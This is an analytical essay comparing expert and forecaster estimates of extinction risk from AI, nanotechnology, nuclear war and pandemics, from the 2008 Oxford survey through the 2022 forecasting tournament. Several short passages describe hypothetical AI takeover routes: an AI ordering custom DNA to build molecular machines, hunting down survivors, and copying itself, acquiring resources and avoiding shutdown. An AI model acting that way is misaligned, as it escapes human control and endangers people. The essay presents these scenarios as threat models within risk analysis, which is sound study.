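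What slow progress in molecular nanotechnology implies about the longer-term risk depends on why it was slow. Jones blamed the difficulty of the science. Drexler thought that misconceptions about the idea had prevented a coordinated effort. Phoenix said that working on it began to hurt scientists' careers in the mid-1990s, partly because leaders of the wider nanotechnology industry feared that talk of its dangers would cost them government money. In 2014 he estimated relevant spending at about $1 million a year, while the US government budgeted more than $1.5 billion for nanotechnology of all kinds in 2015. Phoenix and Drexler had an obvious interest in blaming money and attitudes. But if they were even partly right, the technology is safe mainly because hardly anyone is trying to build it, and a large programme could revive the risk.

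Most of the people Open Philanthropy consulted thought that a programme to develop molecular nanotechnology would be very unlikely to take a close observer by surprise, unless a government worked in secret. That makes it sensible for a funder to wait. But Phoenix thought a secret project could succeed in as little as ten years without warning, since it would not need famous scientists whose absence people would notice.

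Donors also had little to fund. The subject would have scored very well on neglectedness, but Drexler told Open Philanthropy that it had no technical agenda for safety research like the one that already existed for AI. His main proposal was to build factories that could make only a narrow range of products, and he considered this chiefly a problem for institutions. Policy work would have little effect until scientists agreed that the technology was possible, and research to settle that question might bring the danger closer.

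Some of the concern may have moved into scenarios about AI. In his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's 2008 book, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that works out how proteins fold, orders custom DNA from commercial laboratories and uses the resulting proteins to build its first molecular machines. Nanotechnology is then one of the AI's tools, and preventing the disaster means making the AI safe. This would be a good reason to stop listing nanotechnology separately if AI were the only likely way to get it, but a government that built nanofactories without such an AI would still pose the danger Phoenix described. Nanotechnology could also speed up AI, because Drexler estimated that nanofactories could cut the power needed for computing by a factor of about a million. Yudkowsky's scenario cannot by itself have caused the decline, since he published it in the year of the Oxford poll, when the field still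 treated nanotechnology as a major danger of its own.

Drexler later turned to AI himself. When he spoke to Open Philanthropy in 2015, he was still defending the feasibility of nanotechnology. In 2019 the FHI published his report *Reframing Superintelligence*, which argued that advanced AI might take the form of many specialised services instead of a single agent. His change of subject mattered because the field was small, and Open Philanthropy believed that he had done a substantial fraction of all the work on atomically precise manufacturing.

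The organisations working on molecular nanotechnology were small. Phoenix was still research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in 2014, but a year later Open Philanthropy could find no figures for the center's income or assets. In 2013, the Foresight Institute had revenue of $814,135 and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing had $2,194.

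## Expert estimates that ranked the risks, 2008 to 2023

Participants at the 2008 Oxford conference gave superintelligent AI and nanotechnology weapons the same 5% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. Numbers that compare AI with other dangers are mostly people's opinions. Astronomers can work out much of the risk from asteroids by counting them, but nobody can do that for machines and weapons that don't exist yet.

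### The Oxford survey

In the poll that Sandberg and Bostrom reported, participants gave their best guess at the chance of each kind of disaster before 2100, at three levels of severity. The median, or middle, answers were:

| Danger | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
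| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

The ranking of risks depends on the death toll considered. AI ties for first place as a cause of extinction. For a billion deaths, AI's estimated probability is still 5%, but nanotechnology weapons, engineered pandemics and nuclear war are each at 10%. For a million deaths, AI ranks seventh out of eight, below nuclear terrorism.

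Taken at face value, the medians imply that an AI that killed a billion people would almost certainly kill everybody, while only one in ten nuclear wars on that scale would. This is a rough reading, because medians from separate questions need not fit together exactly. Still, the estimates gave anyone concerned with extinction in 2008 a reason to rank AI at or near the top, and anyone concerned with global catastrophes in general a reason to rank nuclear war and engineered disease above it.

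The categories overlap, and the answers are not quite consistent. Participants gave nanotechnology weapons alone a higher chance of causing extinction than all wars together. That makes sense only if they thought people would often use such weapons outside a war, or if they answered each question without checking it against the others.

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, so the medians are too high if some people left a blank to mean zero. They also expected the usual biases, such as giving more weight to dangers that come easily to mind. Their list did not include climate change or asteroids. Some participants added these and totalitarian world government, but the survey can't show where these risks would have ranked.

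People who attend a conference on catastrophes may also be more worried than most. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests how large this effect can be. Before an event at Harvard, audience members put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from AI at 50.5% on average. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 averaged 16.2%. Differences in wording and answer format, and more than two years of AI progress, probably explain part of the gap. A similar bias at Oxford would have raised the estimates but not necessarily changed their order, because the conference covered many dangers.

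### Estimates between 2008 and 2020

For years afterwards, people looking for an estimate of extinction risk turned to the Oxford survey. *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, a forum post written in July 2018 or later, still relied on it for an estimate of about 10% over a century. The post also cited the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, whose economic model assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, or 9.5% over a century. The post described the evidence as weak.

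Aird (2020) collected published estimates in a public database. Several of the early ones cover only the total risk, so they cannot be used to compare one risk with another. In 1996 the philosopher John Leslie thought humanity's chance of surviving the next five centuries was perhaps as high as 70%. In 2003 Martin Rees gave civilisation no better than even odds of lasting to the end of the century.

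In a 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, Pamlin and Armstrong estimated the chance that each of several dangers would, within 100 years, end human life or cause a collapse from which civilisation never recovered. According to Aird, they gave nuclear war 0.005%, climate change 0.01%, nanotechnology 0.01%, and AI anything from 0 to 10%. AI therefore ranked either first or last, depending on which end of its range one used. Their figure for nanotechnology was 500 times lower than the Oxford median for nanotechnology weapons, although the two groups answered slightly different questions.

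Armstrong had sounded much more worried in a 2014 interview, where he put the chance that humanity would not survive AI at between a third and a half and said that his number "fluctuates a lot". He may have been assuming that somebody would build such an AI, an assumption the 2015 estimate did not include.

Aird warned that the estimates in his database are unlikely to be independent, because many of the people who made them had probably seen each other's figures or talked at length. Several similar estimates may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

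### Ord's table

Ord published a much fuller ranking in *The Precipice* in 2020. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020), Aird wrote that he knew of no other single source nearly as comprehensive, and that the Oxford survey came closest. Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe of any kind, not only extinction, in the next 100 years:

| Danger | Chance in the next 100 years |
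|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| **All natural risks** | **1 in 10,000** |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
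| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| **All human-made risks** | **1 in 6** |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

AI accounts for more than half of the total risk in Ord's estimates. He considers it three times as likely as an engineered pandemic to cause an existential catastrophe, and a hundred times as likely as nuclear war. Nanotechnology is no longer listed separately. It falls under "other human-made risks", together with dystopias, microbes from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments, so Ord cannot have put it much above 2%.

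Ord explained how he reached the AI figure in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. He multiplied two chances:

risk from AI = chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century × chance that humanity then loses control of its future = 50% × 20% = 10%

The 50% has some outside support, more than the 20% does, since Ord said it matched the view of the typical AI expert and the results of public surveys. For the 20%, he argued that humans control the planet because of their intelligence and ability to work together, and that a more intelligent machine would take away that advantage. He also said the researchers trying to align AI with human values found the work extremely difficult and were not very hopeful. These are reasons to worry, but they don't justify choosing 20% over 5% or 50%, and people who choose to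 work on a problem are more likely than others to think it serious. Ord himself told 80,000 Hours that an overall risk of 2% would not be very different from his 10% and would not much change what people should do.

He also said he was not claiming AI would cause extinction. An AI that went badly wrong might keep people alive because they were the most interesting thing within its reach. He would still count that as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would no longer decide its own future.

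For nuclear war, Ord multiplied a 5% chance of a full-scale war this century by a 2% chance that it would end humanity's potential, which gives 1 in 1,000. His estimate for AI was a hundred times higher because he thought superhuman AI was ten times as likely to arrive as a full-scale nuclear war, and ten times as likely to do permanent damage if it did. Before researching the book, he had expected a higher figure for nuclear war. One reason he lowered it was that civilisation has arisen independently more than five times, so survivors would probably be able to rebuild it.

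Ord's estimate for climate change rests mainly on what scientists might have missed. He looked at models with up to about 20 °C of warming and still found substantial habitable areas. He left a 1 in 1,000 chance for some mechanism nobody had thought of, citing nuclear winter, which scientists did not identify until almost forty years after the first atomic bombs.

Ord added 0.1% to the climate risk for an unknown mechanism, but put the chance of losing control to a machine that nobody has built at 20%. A sceptic could object that this treats ignorance about AI very differently. Ord replied that a long record can show that a danger is rare, but superhuman AI has no record. He rejected starting from a tiny probability and demanding proof that it should be higher. He thought that if something more intelligent than humanity exists, a reasonable starting estimate for the chance that humans lose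 control is between 5% and 95%.

Much of the ranking depends on this choice of starting point. Someone who gives unprecedented disasters a very low probability until there is strong evidence could rank AI below nuclear war on the same facts. Ord accepted that new evidence could change his large, uncertain estimates the most.

Other estimates from about the same time varied widely. Among the AI safety researchers in Aird's database, Buck Shlegeris put the risk from AI at 50%, Paul Christiano at about 10%, and Rohin Shah at about 5%, which he later seems to have raised to about 9%, though they were not all estimating exactly the same thing. Some other estimates were far lower than Ord's. William MacAskill, like Ord a leading effective altruist, put the total existential risk this century at 1%, which leaves at most 1% for AI. James Fodor, in a direct reply to Ord, estimated the risk from unaligned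 AI at 0.05% and the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics at 0.0002%. His AI figure covers only one route to disaster, and he wrote that nobody should take his estimates very seriously. Like Ord, he still ranked AI above engineered pandemics, though his estimates were hundreds or thousands of times lower.

The estimate for engineered pandemics also has weaker support than its place in the table suggests. In 2017 Millett and Snyder-Beattie put the chance of an existential catastrophe from biological warfare or terrorism at about 0.0000019 a year, or 0.02% a century. Ord's figure is about 175 times higher, though his category is wider. He wrote that each of his estimates "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Aird thought that range was surprisingly confident for such a subject.

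Between the Oxford survey and Ord's table, the estimate for AI doubled from 5% to 10%. This does not show that concern about AI had doubled, because Ord also counted outcomes that people would survive and looked 20 years further ahead. Both differences should have raised the estimate for nuclear war too, but it fell from 1% to 0.1%. The estimated risk from AI went from five times the nuclear risk to a hundred times, mostly because the nuclear estimate fell.

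The table also leaves out indirect effects. Ord thought that eliminating the chance of war between great powers would cut total existential risk by about a tenth, or roughly 1 in 60 in absolute terms, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. That is nearly 17 times his direct estimate for nuclear war. He guessed that climate change adds between 0.1% and 1% in the same way, by straining governments and relations between them. A funder who accepted all of Ord's views could therefore rank work on international peace well above nuclear war's place in his table.

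### Ord's later views

In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reassessed the four best-known dangers. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because emissions were no longer heading for the worst scenario and climate scientists had narrowed the range of warming they thought likely if carbon dioxide doubled, from 1.5–4.5 °C to 2.5–4 °C. He thought nuclear risk had risen, because Russia had invaded Ukraine and the last big arms treaty between Russia and the United States was about to expire. He had kept his nuclear estimate low partly because there was no known way for existing arsenals to cause extinction, but he now expected the arsenals to grow.

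He saw some changes that raised the risk from both pandemics and AI, and others that lowered it. The leading AI systems of 2019 were game-playing agents trained to beat an opponent, which fitted the scenario in his book. Language models are not inherently agents, and their training text includes a great deal about human values. He also welcomed governments starting to take the danger seriously, but the largest technology companies had begun racing each other.

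Ord gave no new numbers because he had usually rounded the old ones to the nearest factor of 10 and thought none of the risks had changed by that much. AI still ranked first, but he did not raise his estimate for it after ChatGPT was released.

His views on timing, however, imply a higher risk. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he gave 2038 as his median date for AI powerful enough to take over the world and at least double the pace of science. His 80% range ran from about three years to more than 100. If the remaining 20% is split evenly between earlier and later dates, he gave such AI roughly a 90% chance of arriving within a century. Replacing the 50% in his 2020 calculation with 90% would raise the risk from 10% to 18%. Ord did not make this estimate himself, and he may also have changed his mind about the chance of losing control.

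### Surveys of machine-learning researchers

The field's critics could dismiss all of these figures as the opinions of people who already worried about extinction. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, sought views on AI from a wider group by surveying researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences.

Researchers in the first survey, in 2016, estimated the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports that their median probabilities were 20% for an extremely good outcome, 25% for a good one, 10% for a bad one and 5% for an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. The median for an extremely bad outcome was again 5% in the 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents, according to *Generative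 AI in Cybersecurity* (2024).

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third survey, from autumn 2023. AI Impacts invited authors from six conferences and journals, up from two, and 2,778 people responded. One question asked for the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which was raised by some very high estimates. Of the researchers surveyed, 68.3% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of that group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

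Answers to the survey's other questions changed greatly with the wording. Researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but when asked about every occupation they gave 2116, although the two mean nearly the same thing. Grace and colleagues cautioned that AI researchers are experts in AI and not in forecasting. A median of 5% from such a survey shows that many researchers take the danger seriously, but it does not measure the risk.

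AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies (a 10% response rate) and analysed 1,580 of them. The median estimate for extinction or severe disempowerment doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%.

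The doubling probably makes the change look larger than it was. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a few changed minds can move a median from 5% to 10%. In 2023, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, already gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In 2024, when AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% did. Nine in ten people did not reply, so the result could also be too high or too low. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less.

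AI was the only danger the four surveys covered, so their results cannot show how it ranks against pandemics, nuclear war or any other danger. A researcher who gave AI 5% might have given nuclear war 10%. Comparing the 5% with Ord's 0.1% for nuclear war would mix differences between the dangers with differences between the people estimating them.

Estimates by users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, allow a comparison of the risks. Their mean estimate in March 2026 was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 of those 5 percentage points, according to an updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a single group of people also answered questions about several dangers.

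### Estimates before and after the shift to AI

The main estimates, in order of date, are:

| Date | Who made the estimate | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Oxford conference participants (median) | Extinction | By 2100 | AI 5%, nanotechnology weapons 5%, engineered pandemic 2%, nuclear war 1% |
| 2015 | Pamlin and Armstrong | Extinction or permanent collapse | 100 years | AI 0–10%, nanotechnology 0.01%, climate 0.01%, nuclear war 0.005% |
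| 2016 | Machine-learning researchers (median) | "Extremely bad", such as extinction | Long run | AI 5% |
| 2017 | Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Existential catastrophe | One year | Biological warfare or terrorism 0.00019% |
| 2020 | Ord | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | AI 10%, engineered pandemics 3%, nuclear war 0.1%, climate 0.1% |
| 2020 | Fodor | Existential catastrophe (AI), extinction (pandemics) | 100 years | AI 0.05%, engineered pandemics 0.0002% |
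| 2022 | Machine-learning researchers (median) | "Extremely bad", such as extinction | Long run | AI 5% |
| 2023 | Machine-learning researchers (median) | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None given | AI 5% |
| 2024 | Machine-learning researchers (median) | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None given | AI 10% |

When Open Philanthropy decided to make AI a priority in 2016, the only estimates comparing AI with other dangers were the first two in the table. In the Oxford survey, AI was level with nanotechnology and barely ahead of war, and Pamlin and Armstrong's range for AI began at zero. Neither was a strong reason to put AI far above everything else. The 10% figure that Open Philanthropy used in 2016 was for the chance that AI would transform the world within 20 years, not the chance of a catastrophe.

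Ord's table was the first in this list to put AI clearly ahead of every other named danger, and it appeared four years after that decision. It may have helped keep money and people moving towards AI, but it cannot have started that shift. Ord also belonged to the community whose priorities were changing, so his estimates may partly reflect arguments that had already persuaded its funders.

Machine-learning researchers' median estimate of the chance of the worst outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so growing alarm among them is also not a good explanation for why AI came to take most of the field's new money over those years. They did come to expect powerful AI sooner. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which they saw an even chance of machines that could do every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

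## The 2022 forecasting tournament and the reliability of the estimates

Respondents to the Oxford and AI Impacts surveys had nothing to gain by being right and did not have to defend their numbers to anyone who disagreed. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and judge predictions, tried to change both conditions with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) argued for four months about AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate change.

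### How the tournament worked

The tournament had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts included 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate change, along with 15 generalists who study long-run threats to humanity. According to figures quoted beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many of the experts therefore had ties to a movement that was shifting its priorities towards AI.

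Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in teams that mixed the two, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts at each stage. The last revisions came on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Paying people for accurate forecasts of human extinction is hard. Nobody could collect a prize for predicting it correctly, and the answers for 2100 will come too late to reward most of the participants. The usual scoring rule would also barely separate their scores. It squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If humanity survives, a forecast of 3% earns a penalty of 0.0009 and a forecast of 0.38% earns 0.000014, on a scale that runs up to 1. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments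 of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit the subject badly because feedback is slow and good short-run substitutes are hard to find.

For forecasts about years after 2030, FRI therefore used "reciprocal scoring". Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. They earned more when those predictions were more accurate. FRI also offered prizes for written arguments that helped other people forecast better.

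Reciprocal scoring rewards knowledge of other people's opinions, which may be wrong. Superforecasters scored higher than experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, points out that superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

### The forecasts

FRI defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. It defined extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000. These were the median forecasts for 2100:

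| Danger | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The expert figures for each danger come from specialists in that danger. The AI figures are from Hadshar, the nuclear figures from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), and the pathogen figures from *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. The pathogen figures are the least reliable. FRI's funders worried that discussing engineered pathogens might give someone dangerous ideas, so FRI left questions about them out of the main tournament and asked them in a separate survey.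 Only seven biorisk experts completed the survey after the tournament, and nobody had debated the answers.

Superforecasters and experts both thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction. Superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons second, while experts ranked engineered pathogens second. Experts also considered AI the most likely cause of a catastrophe, but superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause one.

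The ranking of AI and nuclear weapons also depends on the date. For extinction by 2030, superforecasters gave nuclear weapons ten times the probability of AI (0.001% against 0.0001%), while experts gave both 0.02%. For extinction by 2050, both groups gave AI the higher probability. For catastrophe by 2030, even the experts considered nuclear weapons the more likely cause, at 1% against 0.35% for AI. Someone who worries mainly about the next few years, or about disasters that most people would survive, could use these forecasts to argue that preventing nuclear war should be the priority.

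Hadshar writes that the superforecasters gave much lower absolute numbers than Ord but agreed with him on the ratios between the dangers. The ratios do roughly match for nuclear war and natural hazards, but not for AI. Ord put the risk from AI at a hundred times the risk from nuclear war, while the superforecasters put it at only five times, the same ratio as in the Oxford survey of 2008.

Part of the difference may come from Ord's wider definition, which includes outcomes that people would survive. The tournament's narrower definition probably lowers its figures for AI more than its figures for nuclear war.

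### What the forecasters argued about

Superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI was about 18% of their median probability of catastrophe from AI. For nuclear weapons, the proportion was about 2%. They thought people would survive a nuclear war because a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and nobody would have much reason to bomb the Arctic tundra or isolated Pacific islands. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that AI ranked higher because it could deliberately hunt down survivors. Some participants doubted that an AI would do so, since killing people in remote places would take resources and gain it little. Those who expected extinction listed ways an AI might cause it, including engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and nanobots.

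Forecasters had more history to use for nuclear weapons, but disagreed on how to use it. Most said that a nuclear catastrophe had never happened, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far fewer than 10% of humanity. Others counted the two bombings as one or two hostile uses in 77 years. Some of those who counted zero catastrophes applied the "rule of three", by which an event that has not happened in n years probably has an annual probability below 3/n. That gives an upper limit of about 4% a year, nine times Baum's estimate from the same record. One team noted that the choice of base rate could change an estimate tenfold or more.

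The severity of nuclear winter was another major source of disagreement. Some forecasters thought that a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that even a global war would. The experts' and superforecasters' estimates differed much more for nuclear extinction than for nuclear catastrophe, which FRI took as a sign that the two groups disagreed more about the effects of a war than about its likelihood.

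### Why so few people changed their minds

FRI had hoped that each side would learn from the other. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, wrote that this was puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence about a distant future. They thought it made more sense if participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they reported that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

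Someone who overestimates other people's worry could still be right about AI. The lack of agreement also had more mundane causes. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more concerned about AI, told Alexander's readers that the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions and that he met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many of his fellow superforecasters saw recent progress as more hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. In comments on FRI's announcement, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback from teammates who were mostly anonymous usernames. Another reader put the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. The four months of debate may therefore have involved little sustained argument about AI.

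Nor was the gap mainly about how soon powerful AI would arrive. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070:

| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if such AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
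| By 2200, if such AI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The first row differs from the main results because only some participants answered this survey. Assuming that the technology arrives cuts the ratio between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates from about nine to about six, so most of the disagreement remains. Allowing another century cuts it to a little over two. Superforecasters apparently thought that an AI disaster might well take longer than the experts expected.

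### The follow-up with sceptics and worriers

The Forecasting Research Institute then held a smaller, more intensive discussion among 22 people who disagreed strongly, which it reported in "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk". The "concerned" group, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

The participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would most change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group, or roughly one percentage point out of 20. Neither group moved much towards the other during the study. Their forecasts for the next thousand years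 were closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity, through extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%.

The sceptics therefore thought AI could do harm. Much of their disagreement was about how fast change would come, and how far to trust a chain of reasoning over the general observation that the world usually changes slowly. In the tournament, too, sceptics had pointed to earlier technologies, such as the internet, that affected economic growth less than their promoters predicted. Ord and his critics had disagreed about the same thing when they chose a starting probability for unprecedented events.

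If the most informative question available closes 5% of the gap, ordinary news about AI will probably not settle the disagreement soon. FRI has tried to find better questions. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues asked 21 AI experts and three superforecasters which developments would change their views of the risk, and drew up 75 questions from the interviews.

### The short-term forecasts against the results

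By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), the clearest failure was on AI. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
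|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both the superforecasters and the experts expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, especially the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

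The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. They easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, which is a reason to prefer a group's median to any one person's forecast.

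Participants' accuracy on these questions, which covered the next three years, was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk. FRI concluded that the short-term results give little guidance about whose long-term forecasts to believe. The main reason for trusting the superforecasters over the experts was their record, which had come largely from questions that resolved within about two years.

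The superforecasters' mistake about AI progress may justify raising their estimate of extinction risk, but their own answers suggest a limit to the increase. If fast progress made them certain that AI would replace human labour by 2070, their estimate for 2100 would rise from 0.225% to about 1%, which is still below what the AI experts thought before any such news. In practice they seem to have moved less. FRI went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Astral Codex Ten reports that most kept their old forecasts.

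A smaller change would reverse the superforecasters' ranking of catastrophes. Metaculus users raised their estimate of an AI catastrophe from 6% to 15% between the summers of 2022 and 2023. Alexander calculated that a proportional rise would take the superforecasters' estimate to about 5%. This would put AI above nuclear weapons, which they put at 4%, if the nuclear estimate did not change.

The next large set of forecasts can be checked in 2030. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

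### Criticism of the methods

Researchers had criticised the field's use of numbers before the tournament. In a 2020 article in the journal Futures, Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed published estimates of existential risk and compared the methods behind them on rigour, treatment of uncertainty, ease of use for researchers with few resources, and usefulness for policy. They found no single best method. Their main complaint was that the field kept repeating figures from poor uses of each method when people could have produced better ones.

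Some of the estimators would have agreed that their numbers were unreliable. Paul Christiano, quoted in Aird's database, said of his figure of about 10% for AI, "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers." A funder who used that 10% in a calculation would be giving it more weight than Christiano did.

Seth Baum replied that the easiest methods also tend to give the worst results, so better estimates will usually take more work. He added that people often don't need a probability to make a decision, and that analysts should begin with the decision. For instance, a government deciding whether to install a cheap safeguard against accidental missile launches may need to know only that it would reduce the risk. Beard, Rowe and Fox largely agreed in their rejoinder, but they still thought researchers in such a young field could make easy gains by choosing and applying methods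 more carefully. They also stressed the context in which people make claims about probability.

FRI put far more effort into the tournament than Sandberg and Bostrom had put into their informal poll. The extra work produced clear definitions, written arguments and forecasts that people can check, but it did not produce agreement about the size of the risk. Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share when FRI asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risks, so Baum's point about decisions also applies to these results.

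### Whether the numbers support a ranking

The probabilities are not reliable enough to use as measurements. The tournament's medians for AI extinction differ by a factor of eight, and the follow-up's medians for AI catastrophe differ by a factor of more than 160. Wording can change estimates even more. A comment on FRI's announcement points out that in FRI's survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million when the survey asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An FRI employee replied that the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, but nobody had tested it on them.

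Different groups of forecasters can also contradict each other. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, 41 superforecasters gave a median 1% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10% of humanity, or roughly 800 million people, by 2050. The larger disaster should be less likely, and the five extra years can hardly explain why its estimate is higher.

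Errors of this kind need not change the ranking of dangers if they affect every estimate in the same way. A pessimist might give each danger eight times the probability that an optimist does, and both would still put the dangers in the same order. There is some evidence of this in the tournament, where people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. For extinction, the experts' median estimate was 7.9 times the superforecasters' for AI and 7.4 times for nuclear weapons, so both groups rated extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons.

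The same comparison does not hold for engineered pathogens. The experts' estimate of extinction risk from pathogens was 100 times the superforecasters', so the experts ranked pathogens second and the superforecasters did not. For catastrophe, the experts' estimate was nearly six times the superforecasters' for AI but only twice theirs for nuclear weapons, and the experts ranked AI first while the superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons first.

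Another weakness of the expert ranking is that different specialists supplied the AI and nuclear figures, so it partly compares how worried different professions are. The same 88 superforecasters answered both questions, so their ranking is better evidence for placing AI above nuclear war as a cause of extinction by 2100. It is also more persuasive because they were not especially worried about AI. Their ranking gives much weaker support for placing AI above engineered pandemics, which the participants never debated, and none for calling AI the most likely global catastrophe.

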